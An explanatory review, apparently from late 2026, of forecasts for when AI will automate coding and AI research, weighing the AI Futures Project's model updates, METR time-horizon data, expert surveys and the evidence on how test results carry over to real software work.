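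This is a good argument that the trend must bend upward at some point if AI becomes that capable. It doesn't show that the bend comes before 2028, and Kokotajlo allows that it might be a sudden jump instead of a smooth curve. When he put steady exponential growth into his December model, the automated coder arrived in 2034, five years later than before. With a four-month doubling time, it arrived in 2030. METR found that changing the parameter that controls this part of the model could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

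In December Kokotajlo also thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. He suspected that progress had sped up in 2024 because companies began spending much more on reinforcement learning, and that they couldn't keep increasing that spending at the same rate. By April the new models were still on the fast trend, which is one reason he shortened his estimate of the doubling time.

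### The August update

By August the group had become less comfortable with time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concedes that nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. The group now gives the most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers at AI companies work because of AI.

An uplift of one means that AI makes no difference, so the simplest version of the method extrapolates the uplift minus one:

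$$u(m)-1=(u_0-1)\,2^{m/T}$$

Here *u₀* is the uplift today, *T* is the doubling time in months and *u(m)* is the uplift after *m* months. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. The uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives an arrival date of May 2028.

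This calculation is much less sensitive to the required uplift. The group's full model uses 32 instead of 20, which would delay the date by less than four months. The calculation is more sensitive to how much AI helps now, which is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026. METR's study found 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thinks this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. If the true figure were 1.04, the same calculation would give spring 2030.

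The doubling time also comes largely from what Anthropic's employees report. Their estimates of their uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The group lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Anthropic's Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead of the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it again to five months after considering his colleagues' views. At 3.5 months, his date would be November 2027. If employees overestimate their uplift consistently, the growth they report could still be correct, but not if they have become more enthusiastic over time.

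The third method uses revenue. A leading AI company's annualized revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the authors extend that relationship and guess how much the company would be earning when the automated coder arrives. Kokotajlo was struck that horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date. But he chose the inputs to all three, and the authors acknowledge in the update that they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three independent studies.

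The August forecasts were only slightly earlier than those in April. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model was overconfident in giving a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. He lowered that to 60%, and the chance by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. The forecasters also clarified that their forecasts assume AI companies go as fast as technically feasible, with no regulation or voluntary pause. Someone who thinks a slowdown is likely should expect later dates, even if they accept the rest of the model.

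### The November update

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 without a substantial deliberate slowdown (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median had been around 2030, according to a statement of his quoted in *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

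Their biggest reason was METR's assessment that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. The group calculated from this that AI's help made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

The dates below are all for the superhuman AI researcher, which, unlike the automated coder, needs research taste as good as the best people's. In the group's model, coding is automated first, so a date of 2027 for the researcher suggests 2027 or earlier for the coder.

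| Simple extrapolation | Superhuman AI researcher | What it leaves out or assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 | Leaves out further speed-up from automation |
| Staff's self-reported uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 | Leaves out further speed-up from automation; staff may overstate the uplift |
| Anthropic's automation levels keep rising | Late 2027 | Leaves out further speed-up from automation |
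| Each ECI point adds more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 | Depends on how much AI was already helping a year earlier |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | Assumes that AI can keep speeding up its own improvement through software alone |

For research taste, the same method gives July with an allowance for uncertainty in its inputs and September without one. For the extra uplift from each ECI point, the date is July if we assume that AI gave no meaningful help 12 months ago, and December if we assume that the self-reports are accurate. Three of the five methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, which would make their dates too late. However, all five depend on the recent burst of progress, so their dates would be too early if it turned out to be temporary.

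Lifland and colleagues also looked at only the simulations from their full model in which AI's help made progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026. The median date for the superhuman researcher in those simulations was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required progress to be 1.2 times as fast in May, because the remaining simulations had slower growth.

A rough calculation shows how the model gets to early 2027. In the median simulation, AI has the research taste of a typical AI company researcher by September 2026. The December model puts the best researchers about 3.1 standard deviations above the typical one, and AI's research taste improves by about three standard deviations in a year of progress at the 2025 pace. Matching the best researchers would therefore take about a year at that pace, or six to seven months if progress is 1.7 to 2 times as fast.

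AI's research taste is therefore crucial, and there is now some direct evidence about it. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models designed experiments and interpreted the results on eight research tasks, with the same separate coding agent writing the programs for every model. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, used the computing power for its experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' efficiency on this measure has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. In August, earlier results from what appears to be the same project persuaded Lifland and Halstead that research taste was improving faster than they had thought.

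In the same experiment, however, Sherburn found no speed-up when comparing the models' final scores instead of how efficiently they reached them. By that measure, performance kept doubling about every 14.6 months. The models were also given the research problem, so *TasteVal* doesn't test whether they can choose one worth working on.

The forecast dates move later if AI improves more slowly at the parts of research that are hard to check. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, modified the group's model so that AI improves only a sixth as fast at judging whether a good experimental result reflects something of real value. In the modified model, AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive work arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027. Lifland and colleagues give that milestone a 35–65% chance before 2028. The slower rate is an assumption, but *TasteVal* can't rule it out.

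Tadepalli (2026) objects in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's findings are evidence only about automating AI research. An AI could be better than anyone at AI research and still lack data on other kinds of work. Mowshowitz agrees with the group that progress is likely to be very fast, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

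### What the AI companies expect

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that if the trend holds, AI could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks. METR's chart implies much the same if horizons keep doubling every four months. The Decoder reported in May that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, put the chance of an AI that builds its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. OpenAI announced in September that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

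Anthropic is extrapolating a trend, Clark is giving his personal odds, and OpenAI is stating a goal, which it could set without thinking success likely. None of the three gives a date for the automated coder, though an AI that builds its successor without help would have to be able to do the coding.

Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding agents and raise money from investors who expect the technology to keep improving, so they gain from optimistic forecasts. They also know things that outsiders don't, because they use their models before release and can see how much work those models do. For this reason, Kokotajlo and colleagues give some weight to predictions by the companies' employees. Some employees of AI companies expect an automated coder by 2029, and there would be good reason to doubt that forecast if none of them did. Their belief is only weak evidence for it, though, because other researchers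 expect it to take longer.

### From a long horizon to an engineer's job

The weakest step in the argument is the one from passing long tests to replacing engineers. A METR researcher commenting on the December model asked what a three-year horizon would mean. It might mean that an AI could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the project with less. The researcher also thought that horizons of three years and 125 years were both far longer than necessary. Kokotajlo agreed about the 125 years, but Lifland had used a similar figure himself.

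One defence of requiring such long tasks is that they allow for the unwritten knowledge engineers pick up on the job. An AI that can finish a year-long task from written instructions could perhaps work out much of what a colleague would have told it. But if a test never requires the AI to find out what a customer really wants, passing a longer version is only weak evidence that it can do so.

The horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggests that the 50% horizon may already be between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check. The upper end would exceed Kokotajlo's one-year requirement, though at a lower success rate. If the upper end is right, a one-year horizon on these tasks isn't enough to automate coding, since AI companies still employ software engineers.

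The group's best reply is that it no longer relies mainly on horizons. Uplift is measured on real work, where instructions are incomplete and the code has to be good enough to keep. If AI makes engineers 20 times faster at their jobs, it is hard to argue that AI is only good at tests.

However, uplift measures how much faster people work with AI, and the automated coder has to work without them. If AI did 95% of an engineer's work instantly and the engineer did the other 5% at the old speed, the engineer would be 20 times faster, but the company might still get nothing finished without the engineer. The group's model assumes that AI eventually learns to do every coding task, so the last few percent don't hold it back forever. Halstead sees a risk that they will hold it back for a while. He writes that the growth in uplift might slow before the automated coder arrives if the remaining problem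 is that people can't trust what the AI tells them.

Kokotajlo answers doubts like these by saying that AI has overcome one supposed limitation after another for ten years. The two limitations he takes most seriously are that models don't keep learning on the job as people do, and that they need far more examples to learn from than people do. He thinks companies may be able to work around both by training models on what all their deployed agents experience, updating the models often, and giving them very large files of notes. This might well work, but nobody has yet done it at the necessary scale.

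OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. The agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs, but only 25% of writing code for the systems that run finished models. Doubling the success rate in seven months is very fast progress, but 46% on these tasks is still a long way from 80% on tasks that take a year.

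OpenAI also asked its researchers what share of their team's headcount they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, which is much like the question that defines the automated coder. The median answer was 40%. That is a large share to give up for a tool, but a company with an automated coder would give up all its software engineers to keep it.

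## The view that it will take longer

Forecasters who give later dates disagree with the AI Futures Project for different reasons. Some expect METR's trend to continue but think the pace since 2024 is too expensive to sustain. Others accept that AI may become very capable but think companies will need decades to reorganise around it. Others doubt that language models can ever do everything a good engineer does. These positions are independent and lead to quite different dates.

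### The cost of the recent pace

Much of the improvement since 2024 seems to have come from reinforcement learning on checkable problems. Companies started with so little of it that they could increase it greatly without spending much more in total. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 units of computing power, only one of which goes to reinforcement learning. Multiplying that one unit by ten raises the total to 109, and doing so again raises it to 199, about twice the original. A third tenfold increase raises the total to 1,099, about 11 times the original.

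The LessWrong post that estimated growth at tenfold a year predicts that reinforcement learning will reach this expensive stage in 2026 or 2027, and that horizons would then go back to doubling every seven months. Total computing power has historically grown three- to fourfold a year, and horizons grew at about the same rate before their recent acceleration.

A return to the old pace wouldn't undo the recent gains. After two years of doubling every three and a half months, horizons are about ten times as long as they would have been at the old rate, which puts AI about two years ahead of the old trend. The post's author thinks the recent figures suggest a median of about three years until AGI, so someone can expect a slowdown and still have a short timeline.

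Suppose METR's 50% horizon starts at Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours and doubles every four months until the end of 2026, then every seven months. It would reach about 220 hours in December 2027, 730 in December 2028 and 2,400 in December 2029, compared with 540, 4,300 and 35,000 without the slowdown. The 80% horizon would reach one working year, Kokotajlo's requirement for an automated coder, in early 2031 instead of May 2029.

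The delay could be much longer if AI companies don't automate coding before their budgets stop growing. According to the same post, increasing computing power at the present rate would cost trillions of dollars after 2030. Once budgets stop growing, progress would have to come mostly from more efficient models and chips, which could take many years. This is one reason a forecaster might think automation is more likely to come quite soon or much later than at some point in between.

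Toby Ord of the University of Oxford argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that reinforcement learning is also an inefficient use of computing power. He used benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. A company can improve such a model by giving it more reinforcement learning or by letting it reason for longer each time. Ord found that matching the gain from 100 times as much reasoning typically takes 10,000 times as much training. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning therefore gives only about half the improvement of a tenfold increase in reasoning.

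Companies pay for training once, but they pay for longer reasoning every time somebody uses the model. Ord expects most further gains from this method to require much longer reasoning, so the cost of running the models would rise by orders of magnitude. Mother Jones reported in November 2026 that many OpenAI employees already use AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day.

METR's chart might not show this problem. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, Ord points out that horizons may keep rising partly because companies spend more on reasoning, and that a benchmark which ignores cost might barely reflect the expense. An AI company choosing between engineers and agents would still care about that cost. Ord expects "appreciable slowing" in 2027 or later, not in 2026.

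So far, the forecasters who expected fast progress have been more accurate. The slowdown that Kokotajlo had thought likely hadn't appeared by April 2026. Benjamin Todd (2026) describes a similar mistake in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the two trends, but AI stayed on the faster one.

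The LessWrong post also includes a counterargument to its own case. Horizons grew faster in 2024 and 2025 without a matching increase in the growth of computing power. AI companies had found a way to improve their models with little extra computing power, and they might find another when this one starts to need much more. That is possible, but reinforcement learning itself can't keep growing tenfold within a budget that grows fourfold. The fast trend can continue only if another method takes over, and nobody can predict when researchers will discover one.

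### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, set out the best-known case for gradual change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change nearly everything. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a reliable product, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. Faster invention doesn't necessarily speed up the other two steps. For example, factory owners gained fairly little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, once they had redesigned their factories to suit electric power.

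A software firm that wants to replace engineers with agents has similar problems. It needs to know how often an agent will break something, who will notice, and who is responsible. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time, someone still has to find the 20% of tasks it failed. When the failures are hard to spot, that person has to check everything, and much of the saving disappears.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of gradual progress in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalog of occupations and collected over 60,000 evaluations of AI's performance from experienced workers. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. They found that AI improved broadly across tasks, with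 little sign of it suddenly mastering narrow groups of them.

Gradual progress can still be fast. If the trend persists, Mertens and colleagues expect the best models to succeed at most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030, which would change a lot of office work within four years. But they define success as work of "minimally sufficient quality", and an employer who needs good work, or who can't tolerate one failure in ten, would still want a person involved.

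The commentator Richard Hanania thinks that people who consider AI a normal technology trust market indicators, while those who expect it to bring unlimited prosperity or destroy the world trust people in the industry. A critic who writes as Mouthy Infidel objects that METR's horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index and RE-Bench (a set of AI research tasks) all show exponential growth that implies very short timelines. Hanania replies by citing Naam's argument that such charts can mislead people about real work.

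Hanania's post carried an advertisement from its sponsor, Mechanize, offering software engineers a base salary of $300,000 to $400,000. The offer shows that engineers are still valuable to at least one AI company, but not that they will remain so. An engineer whose output AI has tripled may be worth more than ever until AI can do the rest of the job too, so wages could keep rising until shortly before they fall.

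The fast forecasters can accept most of the normal-technology argument, because an automated coder could be developed at a leading AI company without the wider economy changing. Todd agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. He also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026, so many customers are buying the technology even if this barely shows in national statistics.

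The two sides disagree more sharply about AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that researchers have to manage ambiguous goals and that it can take a long time to learn whether a new algorithm has improved a model. AI research will speed up only modestly if these delays are hard to shorten, even after coding takes little effort. But if AI can shorten them too, AI companies could progress extremely fast while most other firms are still deciding how to use older models.

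### Doubts about language models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued for years that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. In his view, learning to predict text doesn't teach a system how the physical world works or let it plan by predicting the effects of its actions. Gary Marcus has long objected that neural networks are unreliable in situations unlike their training data, and he argues that researchers should combine them with explicit rules and symbols.

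Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, puts AGI a decade away because he thinks current agent designs aren't close to general ability, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). That is much later than the AI Futures Project expects, but well before the dates many surveyed researchers give.

These doubts are common among academics. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) cites a March 2025 survey by AAAI, an association of AI researchers, in which 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. It also cites François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmark and argued in 2024 that the industry's focus on language models had set AGI back by five to ten years.

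The AAAI result is weaker evidence for long timelines than it looks. Respondents assessed the method and didn't give a date for AGI. A respondent who expected researchers to find the missing idea by 2027 could have answered "very unlikely" and still expected AGI before 2030.

The biggest problem for the sceptics is that AI has since done things that some of them thought impossible. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted the kind of progress that AI went on to make in mathematics, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026. It also seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, the most famous in mathematics, although mathematicians could take several years to check the proof.

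The mathematics results have changed some minds. In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville suspected that language models were the wrong tool for forecasting because they didn't seem good at producing new insights. He withdrew that objection in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), since models that solve open problems in mathematics clearly can produce them. He works with a company that builds AI forecasters, so he isn't neutral, but his objection was specific and the evidence went against it.

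Many mathematical answers can be verified, though, so success in mathematics is weaker evidence about the parts of engineering that can't be. Ord likewise thinks that benchmarks in general have become a worse guide to unmeasured abilities since companies began training models on whatever they can reward.

LeCun's objection matters less for coding than for AGI. An engineer can write a payment system without much understanding of how objects move. Marcus's worry about unfamiliar situations is more relevant, since old company software is full of them. The fact that models don't keep learning on the job is also more relevant. If the workarounds Kokotajlo hopes for succeed, agents could automate coding without being AGI in LeCun's sense.

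### What surveyed groups expect

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys LEAP, a panel of AI scientists, economists, and industry and policy experts. It puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a round held from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question was when an AI model would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave even odds of this happening by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037.

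The panel also predicted the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours, or a doubling about every seven months. Three days before the survey closed, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the growth the panel had expected by the end of the year had already happened.

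The experts' two medians are hard to reconcile. If the horizon is 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and keeps doubling every seven months, it reaches eight hours in September 2027. It would only take until 2030 to reach eight hours if each doubling took more than two years. Some experts may have expected a severe slowdown, and others may have answered the two questions without checking one against the other.

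The institute set a much higher bar for AGI. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and expected this in 2050 if it happened. The median superforecaster gave the same probability, but expected it in 2047.

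AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its latest results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024. It emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published in six leading AI venues, received 2,052 responses and analyzed 1,580. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, compared with 2047 in the 2023 survey. When AI Impacts asked instead about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2098.

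TechBullion reported in early 2026 that users of Metaculus, a website where anybody can post forecasts, gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. In July 2026, Metaculus's AGI questions had forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The later date is for a harder test, which includes having a robot assemble a model car.

| Who answered | When | Event | 50% date |
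|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 2028 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 2030 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Panel agrees AGI exists, if it does so before 2100 | 2047 |
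| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Panel agrees AGI exists, if it does so before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | 2098 |

Of these questions, the one on eight-hour tasks comes closest to asking about the automated coder, but Kokotajlo requires an 80% horizon of about 2,000 hours, which is eight doublings longer. If the horizon doubles every seven months, starting in the middle of the year each group named, the superforecasters' answer would put the automated coder in early 2033 and the experts' would put it in early 2035. Those dates are later than the AI Futures Project expects, but far earlier than the AGI dates in the same survey.

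### Why the dates are decades apart

The wording of a question can move the answer by decades even when the same people answer it. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed put 56 years between machines being able to do every task and machines being able to do every occupation, although an occupation is a collection of tasks. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the same gap in the 2023 results. Taken literally, the answers mean that AI will do everything better than people and that society will then make little use of it for several generations.

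*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, explains the gap by treating full automation as also requiring economic deployment. But AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption", though some may have thought about adoption anyway. It's also easier to imagine a machine doing any task in the abstract than working as a surgeon or a head teacher.

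A single median hides much of this confusion. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations and reporting a range. Combined this way, the surveyed experts' answers give a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The experts expected software milestones much sooner. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports the 2023 round, researchers gave at least a 50% chance that AI could build a payment-processing site by 2028. Quoting only the date for all occupations therefore misrepresents what these researchers expected in programming.

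The LEAP and AI Futures Project dates also both depend on conditions, and removing those conditions would move the dates later. The LEAP date of 2050 applies only if the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, and the overall chance would not reach 50% until the late 2050s. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

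The LEAP question also asks what the panelists will agree on, which is not quite the same as what AI can do. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises an earlier question on similar grounds. The panelists had estimated what share of the panel would describe progress as "rapid" in 2030, and the report treated their answers as the probability of rapid progress. If every panelist were certain that 30% of the panel would choose "rapid", they would all answer 30%, even though they were sure that most of the panel would not choose it. The AGI question does ask for a probability, but the date would still be later if experts were slow to accept that AGI had arrived.

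Some of the answers are old. Researchers answered the AI Impacts survey before Anthropic released Claude Code and before METR published its time horizons. The survey probably also underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts looked for participants. News reports can be out of date too. In October 2026, Voss reported that Kokotajlo expected AGI in 2034, but that was Kokotajlo's forecast in January, and he had since moved it earlier.

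More recent answers would probably narrow the gap but not close it. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panelists in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a ten-point scale. In nine months of rapid progress, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and 74% of participants stayed within a point of their first answer. The experts gave the highest probability to level 8, a "technology of the century" such as electricity. That is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by a normal technology, although the experts also gave a 35% chance to something bigger.

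Experts still disagree, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in its forecasts to differences between them. They differ, for example, on whether AI can greatly speed up its own development. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts said 20% and superforecasters 8%. The estimate rose only to 18% even assuming that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, though the AI Futures Project would expect AI to be speeding up research a great deal by then.

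All of these surveys predate METR's November 2026 report on the speed of progress at Anthropic. The LEAP round after the one on timelines, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked about catastrophes and cybercrime instead. Croxton (2026), *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported that some experts have reacted to METR's report and now think superintelligent AI could arrive in 2027. But Mother Jones notes that Anthropic withheld the most important data behind METR's finding, and that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure. Journalists are also more likely to quote an expert who has changed their mind than one who still expects AGI in 2050, so these reactions can't show how far the typical expert has moved.

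## Whether test results carry over to real software work

Forecasters on both sides accept that AI's time horizons on METR's tests have grown quickly, but they disagree about how well those horizons carry over to real work. If an AI that can do ten-hour tasks in a test can do only one-hour tasks for an employer, the dates in forecasts based on the test results may be too early.

How much too early the forecasts are depends on whether the gap between test results and real work changes over time. A constant gap has the same effect as a constant error in METR's human times, so even a tenfold gap would delay the forecast dates by only about a year if horizons double every four months. A gap that keeps widening could delay them by decades. Most of the evidence is about how well AI does real work now rather than how fast it is improving at that work.

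### Why tests may be easier than work

METR's original paper lists five differences between its tasks and real ones. A program scores every task, which rules out work whose quality is a matter of opinion. The AI never has to cooperate or compete with anybody. It seldom has to conserve a limited resource, and a single mistake seldom ruins the result. The environment usually changes only when the AI changes it.

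A test task about changing how an online shop charges sales tax would state the rule, prevent anyone else from editing the code, and supply a program to check the answer. An engineer making the same change at a real shop has none of these advantages. A colleague may be editing the same files that week, the accountants may disagree with the lawyers about the rule, and a mistake could overcharge thousands of customers before anybody notices.

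METR scored its tasks on 16 factors of this kind, which it calls "messiness". Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and he argues that METR should have made this its main result. But the models tested date from early 2025 or before, and METR found that success had risen about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones. The messiness scores therefore suggest that METR's horizons are too long for real work, but not that they grow too fast. They can't settle the question of growth, because even METR's messiest task is scored by a program.

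Some models may also have been trained on the answers. Around 34% of the tasks in HCAST, the suite that supplied 97 of the original 170 tasks, have public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the groups of related tasks that METR used. Eleven had public solutions, and in another ten the tasks themselves were public. Memorised answers would inflate the measured horizons, and would also make growth look too fast if newer models were trained on more of them than older models were.

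Witkin's harshest criticism concerns the people METR timed. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional contacts and got about three successful attempts per HCAST task. He considers this sample too small and unrepresentative to be scientific. He also objects that METR paid people $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more by taking longer.

A bonus for speed reduced the incentive to work slowly for more hourly pay. Whoever finished a task fastest also received their hourly rate multiplied by the average time everyone took. Someone who stretched a four-hour task by an hour would gain an hour's pay but risk losing a bonus of about four hours' pay. People with no hope of being fastest still had a reason to take their time, so the human times may be somewhat too long.

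The small sample matters more for a single task than for the trend. Three people can easily give a misleading time for one task, but errors in different directions partly cancel out over 97 tasks. A bias that all the testers share, such as being new to the code, remains, though it needn't affect the doubling time.

METR concedes part of this criticism. It published the list of differences, and Lee quotes one of its researchers, David Rein, insisting that the measurements are extremely noisy. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) more than doubled the number of tasks that take eight hours or more, which makes the estimates for the best models more precise but doesn't make the tasks more like a job. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written by a METR employee, describes METR's software tests as among the hardest and best available. That may well be right, but the tests could still be a poor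 guide to what an AI can do for an employer.

### Success on real tasks at OpenAI and Google

The success rates that OpenAI reported in November 2026 come from tasks its own researchers wanted done. Between March and October, success without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

The rates vary widely by kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's summary with figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some categories are broader than others and may overlap.

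| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---:|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run finished models | 25% |

The agents do best at reading and reporting, and worst at building software that other systems depend on. The 46% figure averages over both kinds of work, so it is not a success rate for coding. Some of the work an automated coder would have to take over is near the bottom of the table.

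It is harder to tell whether an agent succeeded at real work than on a test, because nobody has written a program to score real work. For its September report, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge each session and excluded those with uncertain outcomes, but it revised its method for the November report. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's researchers say that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. If the classifier also misses these mistakes, the true success rates are lower than reported.

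In another respect, the November figures understate how useful agents are, because they count only success without help. In the September report, which covered January to July, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Some interventions rescue an agent from a dead end, but others may only supply a detail that the researcher forgot to mention. An agent that needed one extra message may still have saved its user most of a day.

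Researchers can also put up with many failures when each attempt takes little of their time. By October, OpenAI's agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, compared with about half a workday in May. More than two-thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports a small internal poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. OpenAI has an interest in publishing results like these, although it also published the 25% figure.

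The improvement since March is hard to interpret because, as OpenAI warns, researchers may now delegate different work. The figures understate progress if researchers give agents harder tasks as the models improve, and overstate it if researchers have learned what agents are good at and do the rest themselves. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, which is one advantage an artificial test has over workplace data.

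Google published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* puts the 80% horizon for work inside Google at around nine minutes. Google's chart covers only one period, so it is evidence about Argon's present ability but not about growth.

### How large the gap is

Naam compares these results with the horizons that forecasters infer from tests. For OpenAI, he estimates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on real work. He also infers METR horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at about five points per doubling. These are 33 times as long as the real horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. At those horizons, the models would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine hours at OpenAI and six hours at Google. The fast scenario in *AI 2027* is off by even more, a factor of over 100.

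Some of this gap comes from converting index points to hours. METR's last direct measurement, 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, is only about 12 times as long as 16 minutes. But Mythos Preview is older than the models OpenAI's staff were using in October, so that comparison probably understates the gap.

Naam's 16 minutes is longer than the horizon OpenAI's figures give directly. He adjusted it upward because researchers sometimes ask for something ambiguous or impossible, and because an agent's tools sometimes break. Failures like these have an especially large effect on the 80% horizon. If a tenth of all requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. With the curve from the earlier worked example, where β is 0.6, this cuts the 80% horizon by more than half but the 50% horizon by only about a quarter. If a fifth of requests were impossible,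 even a perfect agent would succeed at only 80% of them all.

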